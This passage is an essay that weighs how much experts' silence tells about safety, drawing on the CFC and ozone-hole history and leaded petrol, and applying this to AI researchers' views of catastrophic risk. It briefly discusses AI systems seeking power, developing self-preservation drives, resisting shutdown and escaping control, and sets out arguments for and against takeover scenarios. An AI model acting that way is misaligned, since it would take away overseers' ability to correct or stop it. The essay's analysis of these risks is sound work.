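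These denials came with reasons, so outsiders could test them. The complaint about the models had some force, since they had just been found to leave out something important, chlorine nitrate. The association also took comfort from measurements of total ozone, but these were much weaker evidence because they would probably have shown no clear loss whether or not CFCs were destroying ozone. Scientists expected a global loss of only about 1% a decade and did not think they could distinguish it from natural variation for ten years or more (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). Ward had conceded in 1976 that so small a loss would be hard to detect.

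### The ozone hole and NASA's flagged readings

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level). In 1984 it was below 200. The loss was far larger than the models had predicted, and it occurred where few people had thought to look. Later work traced it to chlorine reactions on the icy clouds of the polar stratosphere. Even the scientists who had worked on the problem for a decade and were right about the cause had badly underestimated how fast the damage could come.

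According to a popular story, NASA's satellites detected the hole first, but its software threw the low readings away. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* tells a version of this story as an example of how assumptions can lead researchers to prejudge results. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim investigated the story and printed a reply from Richard McPeters of NASA in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). McPeters wrote that the software never discarded data, but flagged values below 180 Dobson units as possible errors because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983. He blamed the myth on a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview.

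NASA was about nine months behind, so it did not process the readings from October 1983 until the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters, who were involved, say that the team spotted the sudden rise in flags within hours. It then checked the readings against the ground station at the South Pole, which was wrongly reporting normal values of about 300 units because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths. New data from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference to be held the following August, but Farman's group published in the meantime.

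Farman's account was less kind to NASA. A reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Farman said that NASA was flagging some 70% of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". The conference summary Schmidt posted supports NASA on the main point, since the team wrote it five months before Farman's paper came out, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone noticed the flags.

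Scientists may have had an earlier chance to notice the ozone loss. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting where NASA's software had failed to process satellite readings from 1970 and 1971. The failures clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour at a meeting in 1978 without resolving the matter. Kleespies considers the cluster an early sign of ozone loss, but this is doubtful because October ozone at Halley Bay did not start to fall until the late 1970s.

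Researchers also missed warnings. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay. The letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there told the satellite team. The Halley Bay figures were not in the international archive NASA used for its checks. In 1984 a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station, but hardly anyone noticed.

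By the end of 1984, three groups had seen unusually low ozone over Antarctica, but the public had heard nothing. This silence had a different cause from the one before 1974. The groups had looked, but they were checking their instruments and didn't know about one another's results. Careful scientists often stay quiet for a while about a real danger, particularly if it is so surprising that a broken instrument seems more likely.

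### Which practitioners to listen to

Before 1974, silence from industry and atmospheric scientists was weak evidence that CFCs were safe for the ozone layer, though it might have seemed reassuring. The people who made CFCs and designed refrigerators knew the product thoroughly but had little reason to study the stratosphere. Atmospheric scientists had little reason to think about refrigerants until Lovelock showed that the gases were building up.

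After 1974, atmospheric chemists and CFC manufacturers gave very different accounts of the danger to the ozone layer. The chemists warned the public within months of finding the problem and had largely confirmed it within about two years, while manufacturers were still disputing it in 1981. Anyone who expected the builders of a technology to be the first to warn about it would have listened to the manufacturers.

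In AI, the word "practitioner" can likewise leave unclear whether it means people who train models or people who study how those models might get out of control. Rowland and Molina, who found the danger of CFCs, belonged to neither of the professions that had been quiet about them, so a count of silent experts in either field would have left them out.

### Undone science

Sociologists call questions that a field leaves unstudied "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines the term as research that scientists and funders leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, although social movements or other civic groups say it is needed.

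In one of their cases, North American regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted those that proved harmful. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, argued that there were far too many of these chemicals to assess individually, and that governments should treat the whole class as suspect. The chemical industry replied that each product had to be judged on its own properties. Whoever was right, regulators could have published safety studies for decades without settling whether the whole class should be treated as suspect. The amount of safety research in a field is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has studied a particular hazard.

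For most of the CFC era, the ozone question does not quite fit the definition of undone science, because no outside group was asking for the research. Frickel and colleagues mention another term, nescience, for ignorance so complete that people don't know there is anything to ask. An outsider can often detect undone science by finding out which studies the critics want and whether anyone has done them, but can't detect nescience this way because nobody is asking for studies. People have been raising the question of catastrophic AI risk in public for decades, so it is at worst undone science, and an outsider can check how much of the work exists.

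### Could anyone have known sooner?

It would surely be unfair to hold this silence against the chemists of 1930, who could hardly have predicted the ozone hole. A timeline from the University at Albany dates the first theory of why there is an ozone layer to that same year. Later chemists had less excuse. In 1950 David Bates and Marcel Nicolet proposed that hydrogen compounds destroy ozone catalytically, and by the early 1960s scientists needed a process like this to explain how much ozone there was. But nobody had yet measured CFCs accumulating in the air.

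The European Environment Agency accepts that before 1974 people did not recognize that an ozone hole was possible, but argues that they knew enough from the start to be wary of CFCs. The chemicals were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Those are reasonable grounds for examining a product more closely, but they would not have led anyone to study its effect on ozone in particular.

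The argument from silence doesn't depend on whether the chemists were to blame. Silence is weaker evidence of safety when people had a better excuse for not knowing. If nobody could have known, the chemists were blameless, but they would have been equally quiet with or without a danger, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and their silence is no evidence either way.

The silence was not a reason for alarm either. In 1965, it would have been reasonable to think CFCs were safe because very few household products damage the upper atmosphere, though that conclusion happened to be wrong. But it would have been a mistake to become more confident because no refrigeration engineer had ever mentioned the ozone layer, even if CFCs had turned out to be harmless.

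## Whether AI researchers would recognise the danger

Unlike the chemists who developed CFCs, AI researchers have heard other people describe the supposed danger for years. In 2008–09 the president of the AAAI commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI, including the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence. But the second premise of the argument from silence also requires that researchers who looked would have recognised a real danger, and that depends on what they know.

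At least three kinds of knowledge matter: how present systems work, how fast their capabilities will grow, and how future systems would behave in a society that relied on them. When people call someone an AI expert, they usually mean that the person knows how present systems work.

Practitioners know far more than outsiders about AI models, such as which tasks make them fail and what it takes to train one. But a language model learns its behaviour from data instead of following code that engineers write line by line, and the people who trained it often can't say why it gave a particular answer. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20% of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

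Knowledge of how fast capabilities will grow is scarcer. Frontier-lab staff see new models before the public, which helps them predict the next year but is less help with the next fifteen, which also depend on investment, chip supplies and government policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts and found no systematic differences between those of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. If technical training gave much insight into the pace of progress, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed from the rest, unless the other groups had already learned what the computer scientists knew.

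Nobody has seen how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave in society. Safety researchers study part of the question by looking for early signs in current models. Other parts are questions for economists, people who study arms races and people who know how governments react in a crisis. Even a brilliant designer of neural networks may understand those parts no better than a well-informed journalist.

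### How well researchers know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how familiar AI experts are with the case for danger. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

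Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is limited evidence that researchers have recognised the danger, because the statement is easy to agree with and 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

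Field also asked about terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. That leaves about 16% who knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is probably higher. The share who had at most heard of the term was 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, and 33% for the alignment problem.

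People can have an idea without knowing its name, though. Just over half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means. Respondents also had gaps in their own subject, as about 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory. Presumably many of them still trained models successfully.

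Respondents who knew less about safety concepts tended to worry less. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

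Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. But worried people also have more reason to read about the danger, so the worry may have come first. Grace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own survey, in which respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. In Field's sample, the safety researchers could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry, because they know the terms from their jobs and were far more worried than the other respondents. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

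An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three of the passages were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were keeping people calm, the warnings should have worried them. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted similarly to strongly contrasting passages. However, only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading doesn't give someone a good knowledge of a subject. Many researchers may still be calm because they don't know the arguments, but Field's data can't show that.

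### Why colleagues dismissed the question

In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger recalls that before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assumed that researchers "must have good reasons" for not worrying about extinction.

Ten years in the field changed Krueger's mind about whether AI researchers would recognise the danger. By 2012, after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and were working on narrower goals such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments. Krueger adds that no safe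 experiment can show for certain whether an AI system would kill everyone, which makes the danger awkward for a field that settles most of its disputes by experiment.

The ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research gives a similar history. The field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and other computer scientists were often sceptical of it. Even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". They learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role.

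Researchers with a professional habit of not speculating would keep quiet about a distant danger whether or not it was real, so their silence from those years is weak evidence either way. But how people came to hold an opinion doesn't show that it is false. Anyone in 1990 who dismissed talk of human-level AI because the field had so often failed to deliver was right about at least the next twenty years. Krueger is also describing colleagues on the other side of a dispute, who might well give a more flattering account of their reasons.

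### What the sceptics know

Practitioners who doubt the danger can draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, because they spend their working lives with systems that break in stupid ways. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another objected that forecasts of very capable AI extrapolate a trend, and that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually give transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics.

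The AAAI's report offers some evidence of how common such doubts are. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on it and also asked the wider community for its views. In a survey of 475 people, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from fewer than 475 people.

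This is an informed judgment about the technology and deserves some weight. If today's methods can't produce AGI, adding more chips and data to them won't produce a superintelligence that takes over the world. But the respondents weren't judging the danger. AGI might come from some other approach, perhaps quite soon. Russell, who contributed to the report, both warns of catastrophe and criticises the "vast investments in scaling", as TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another finding from the same survey, that 77% of respondents prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. People who thought the technology harmless would have less reason to set that priority.

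In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could wipe people out. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI does none of these at present. In their account, AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. That would change only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Long before then, people would pass what the essay calls checkpoints, such as a government starting to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, and could step in.

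Readers can test this argument, for instance by tracking how much of the supply chain still needs human workers. It depends largely on whether people would stop at a checkpoint. Krueger thinks many people might deploy a system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. Richards and colleagues expect people to be more careful. Knowing how neural networks work can't settle this disagreement, because it is about competition and politics.

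Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher and teacher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter published a week after the CAIS statement, that he could not see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He thought the fears resembled earlier panics about cars and elevators. But because respected colleagues disagreed, he felt he should keep an open mind, and he planned to talk to people who might explain how AI could lead to disaster. An expert's failure to find a danger is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence when the expert has only begun to look. Competent people can also come close to a hazard and still miss it, as Bryce's 1971 memo at 3M shows.

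Sceptical practitioners sometimes use the argument from silence too. Ng cites Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, for the claim that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community doesn't share the safety researchers' views. Richards and colleagues suspect that most researchers regard extinction as a distant likelihood, and suggest that this may be why those researchers still work in the field. Practitioners know better than outsiders what their colleagues think, but these are still impressions of other people's beliefs. They add much less to the case than the arguments about chips and supply chains in Richards and colleagues' essay.

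### How well researchers have predicted progress

Many researchers are calm because they expect progress to be slow. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and Etzioni said much the same in 2016. So it matters how good researchers are at predicting the pace of their own field.

Several sets of forecasts can now be compared with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that subject experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do various tasks, and Murphy and colleagues surveyed their expert panel in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what that panel expected in April and May 2026.

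| Forecast | What the experts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% chance of the actual outcome | AI systems reached it in July 2025 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Even odds by about 2045 | AI produced major results in 2026, at least one of them largely unaided |
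| Grace and colleagues, 2023: a famous unsolved problem, without human input | Even odds by about 2050 | Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with some guidance |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025: AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | 60% chance | The same proof, 14 years early |
| Same panel, spring 2026: longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

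The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, chosen in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*), so the proof doesn't strictly meet Grace's condition of no human input. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) comes closer, because an internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The result overturned a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

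A forecast of even odds by 2050 allows for success in 2026, so no single row of the table proves the forecasters wrong. But in nearly all the surprises, AI advanced faster than forecast. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, since the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

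The answers were also inconsistent. Grace's respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. In a survey only a year earlier, respondents had given 2060 rather than 2047 for the first event.

Some enthusiasts have instead overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and another who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. Neither happened. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four tasks from a list drawn up for a bet about AI progress.

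People who worry about AI have a mixed forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters, mostly early in their careers, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They predicted most benchmark scores for the end of 2025 fairly well. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, for example, their median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on AI's wider effects. They underestimated the leading labs' annualised revenue, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion, and overestimated public concern about technology by about a factor of three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Their forecasts looked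 only a year ahead, so their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that worried people are better forecasters than the experts of 2022. But the pattern suggests that someone can predict capabilities well without being able to predict what society will do with them.

### From forecasts of progress to judgments of risk

Researchers who were calm because AGI seemed far away now have less reason to be. Their confidence rested on a kind of forecast that their field has repeatedly got wrong. Those errors don't count in the same way against Richards and colleagues, whose argument about supply chains could still hold even with much faster progress in software, as long as robots stayed well behind.

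Researchers who misjudge how fast AI will advance may still be right about its dangers. AAAI's report says that five years earlier, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering leading AI systems with plain English statements, such as an instruction to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. This unexpected capability was good news for anyone who feared that machines would never understand what people want, though the report also calls today's methods of this kind extremely brittle.

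The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate the tournament's participants had been on short-term questions with the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the results don't show whose view of extinction to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that experts' forecasts of AGI are hard to calibrate because experts cannot have a track record on it. The same is true of estimates of extinction, including the 5% median in Grace's surveys and the much higher figures from people who work on the risk.

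A poor forecasting record weakens the inference from silence, because it lowers the chance that practitioners would have recognised a danger that depends on rapid progress. In the earlier example of an attentive field, that chance was 0.8, and silence cut the probability of a serious hazard from 10% to 5.1%. If the chance is 0.3, with everything else unchanged, silence cuts the probability only to 8.2%. Neither 0.8 nor 0.3 is an estimate for AI. Someone who thinks 0.8 is right for AI has to explain why researchers would be so much better at foreseeing its dangers than they have been at foreseeing its abilities.

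## Silence under industry control of research: leaded petrol

A practitioner who recognises a danger still has to speak, and other people have to accept that the speaker knows about it. The history of leaded petrol bears on both steps. American scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale in 1923, and again in 1925, in public and in front of the manufacturers. For about the next forty years they put up little effective opposition, while cars spread lead over every city in the country.

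Tetraethyl lead is a liquid additive that stops engines from knocking, which allows higher compression and more power. Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors discovered its effect in December 1921. General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey later sold it through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation. They called the fuel "Ethyl", leaving lead out of the name.

### Warnings before the first sale

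Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz) traces the government's response through its archives. The official whose division would have run experiments objected that they might take a year, and advised the service to rely on the industry's data. But when the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", though nobody had taken any experimental data.

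In 1922, the manufacturers approached scientists including Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on poison gases. According to his account in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he and others offered to investigate if they could do so freely, and the company dropped the matter.

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to run animal experiments instead. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism", and in August the Ethyl Corporation also required its "approval", which amounted to a veto. Bureau staff kept the word "lead" out of their internal letters in case the letters leaked.

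### The deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill out of 49 workers. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the deaths there at seven. Men had already died at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, but outsiders had not connected those deaths.

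Workers knew something was wrong long before the newspapers did. They called the additive "loony gas", and the Deepwater plant "the House of the Butterflies", because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. The New York Times eventually uncovered more than 300 poisonings at Deepwater in two years. A local editor told the Times that DuPont suppressed news about the plant, which was probably why his own paper had not reported one worker's death. Local readers could not rely on their paper to tell them that the plant was poisoning hundreds of their neighbours.

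The companies blamed the victims. Midgley told reporters that workers had ignored instructions, and he washed his hands in the additive to try to show that it was harmless. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel anyway.

The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. Specialists at Harvard called the work inadequate. But in November a New York Times editorial described the chemists' case for carrying on as "the scientific view of the matter, as opposed to the sentimental". This implied that the objections were sentimental, although doctors who specialised in industrial poisoning had raised scientific ones.

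### "No reports" as an argument in 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought manufacturers, health officials, university scientists and trade unionists together in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that fears did not justify abandoning it. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American authority on lead poisoning, said that a manufacturer might control conditions inside a factory, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, and she urged the chemists to find another additive. Kovarik shows that the chemists already knew of alternatives. In an internal memo, Midgley had described alcohol, which also prevents knocking, as the fuel of the future.

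Henderson calculated that someone on a busy street might breathe in half a milligram of lead in ten hours, and cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. In a speech a month earlier, he had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in "nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He therefore expected silence even if the danger was real.

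Defenders of leaded petrol explicitly used the argument from silence. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, wrote to the health commissioners of 13 cities, and none of the eleven who replied had heard of anyone falling ill from the fuel. Hayhurst argued that more than two years of sales and months of publicity "should have sufficed to bring out some mishaps". Commander Wilson of the US Navy said that crews would object at once to a fuel they thought dangerous, and none had objected to this one. But he also reported that they had rejected two other fuels because of the smell, while they spilled leaded petrol on themselves without complaint. This suggests that the crews were judging fuels by smell rather than by toxicity.

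Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group, replied that "you can not rely on negative evidence" for a hazard that might affect almost a million workers. Henderson thought that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. If he was right and a hundred people with mild poisoning each saw a different doctor, the chance that every doctor would miss it was 0.999^100, or about 90%. So the replies from Ohio were almost as likely if leaded petrol was slowly poisoning people as if it wasn't. They were much better evidence against an outbreak like the one at Bayway, which any doctor would have noticed.

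Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. He sat on the editorial committee of the *American Journal of Public Health* and had written an unsigned editorial for it endorsing claims of "complete safety". Rosner (2026) recounts in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us* how the journal found this out sixty years later and in effect apologised.

In private, Hayhurst was less sure. Days before the conference, he wrote that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked the recipient to keep his remarks confidential. Both men had looked into the danger and recognised that it was at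 least possible, but they kept their doubts from the public.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe answered Henderson at the conference. Kehoe was a Cincinnati doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the poisonings. He promised that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show that it posed "an actual hazard". Until then, he thought, people should judge such a useful material "solely on the basis of facts". Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted the industry to have to prove instead that the lead was not poisonous.

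Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that Kehoe's rule shaped American policy on lead for decades. The rule was partly sensible, because nobody can prove a substance harmless in every circumstance, and a government that demanded such proof would have to ban nearly everything. But it allowed sales to continue for as long as evidence of harm was missing, so the manufacturers had little reason to look hard for it. Anyone who wanted a restriction had to pay for the research or persuade the government to do so. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who pointed out that the Ethyl Corporation would do well whether or not the lead was harmful, since selling harmless lead would have been the right decision and proving harm would take a long time.

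The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the conference called for a new study paid for entirely from public funds, which at first seemed like a victory for the critics. The U.S. Public Health Service published the results in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), along with a report from a committee of seven experts. The investigators examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati, some of whom had used leaded petrol for up to two years. After seven months the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel.

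The study got that result because it was too short to detect slow damage and included no children, who turned out to be the most vulnerable. Industry funding can't explain it. The committee admitted the study was too short, warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many committee members thought the study "half baked".

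Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926. The Public Health Service did not fund the follow-up research. Kehoe argued that, without evidence of immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further research, which he then carried out.

### Forty years of normal lead

The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which the university paid. He was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. *Round and Round It Goes* describes American lead research after the 1920s as dominated by the industry, and by Kehoe in particular. He led several national bodies in occupational medicine, so anyone who had asked for the country's top expert on lead would probably have been sent to him.

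Kehoe gave volunteers measured amounts of lead to eat or breathe, sometimes for years. He concluded that the body naturally absorbs lead and can get rid of it, that lead is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, around the level at which a doctor would see symptoms. His experiments could not rule out damage that a doctor wouldn't see, especially in children.

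The belief that lead in the body was natural rested on a mistake about control groups that was already visible in 1925. Kehoe told the conference that he had tested leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs, and that untreated animals had ended up with about as much lead in their bodies as treated ones. He realised that dust from old cans of the additive stored in the same room had contaminated all the animals, and said that this had spoiled the experiment.

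Kehoe had also tested people. His controls were ten men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, a city where he said nobody had sold leaded petrol. To his surprise, they too were excreting lead. This time he argued that the lead in exposed workers was of no particular importance because the controls had just as much, rather than concluding that contaminated controls had spoiled the comparison.

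Scientists in the room objected. Flinn said even among 500 men who worked with lead, only 20% had it in their urine. Aub had analysed bones from 26 people with amputated limbs and found stored lead in only seven. Howard Haggard, a colleague of Henderson's at Yale, thought Kehoe's controls must have been exposed somehow.

Kehoe was right that ordinary Americans carried lead, and Aub's methods were probably not sensitive enough to find it. But comparing two groups shows only whether one has more lead than the other. If paint, pipes, food and fumes have exposed everybody, both groups will have high levels, and those levels will look normal because they are common.

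### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with no training in medicine, exposed this error. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair kept getting into his samples, so he developed much stricter methods of keeping it out. He then realised that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural background level.

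According to Caltech's *Getting Lead Out*, most people in 1965 believed that natural and industrial sources contributed about equally to the lead people took in. In a paper that year, Patterson used geochemistry to estimate how much lead people would carry without industry, so he did not need to find anyone who had never been exposed. His estimate was about a hundredth of what Americans carried. He also put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with about 1 microgram in cities, which is 2,000 times as much. Kehoe had estimated that 100 micrograms was safe.

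These ratios removed the main reason for assuming that this much lead was safe, which was the belief that people had always lived with it. The ratios alone did not prove harm, since even a large multiple of a tiny dose can be harmless. Patterson went further, writing that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Some readers found this prophetic and others absurd, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*.

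Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that people could face the argument and demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Kehoe said leaded petrol was not a public health problem, while Patterson attacked health agencies for working with the industry to decide whether the public was in danger.

According to Kovarik, Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job over this stand, because oil-industry members of a Caltech advisory board pressed his dean to let him go. He found other backers, and his work on polar ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that lead levels had risen steeply since the industrial revolution. A toxicologist who needed industry money for a laboratory would have had even more to lose by saying the same thing.

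### Children's teeth and the phase-out

Patterson had shown how much lead levels had risen, but not what lead did to people who seemed healthy. Herbert Needleman, who worked in paediatrics and psychiatry, tested this by measuring the lead in children's milk teeth, which store it for years, whereas blood mainly reflects recent exposure.

In 1979, Needleman and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of teeth collected from young schoolchildren in two cities near Boston. They compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. None of the 39 other factors the team examined, including features of the children's families, explained the gap. Teachers rated the behaviour of 2,146 children, and reported problems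 such as distractibility more often as the lead level in the children's teeth rose.

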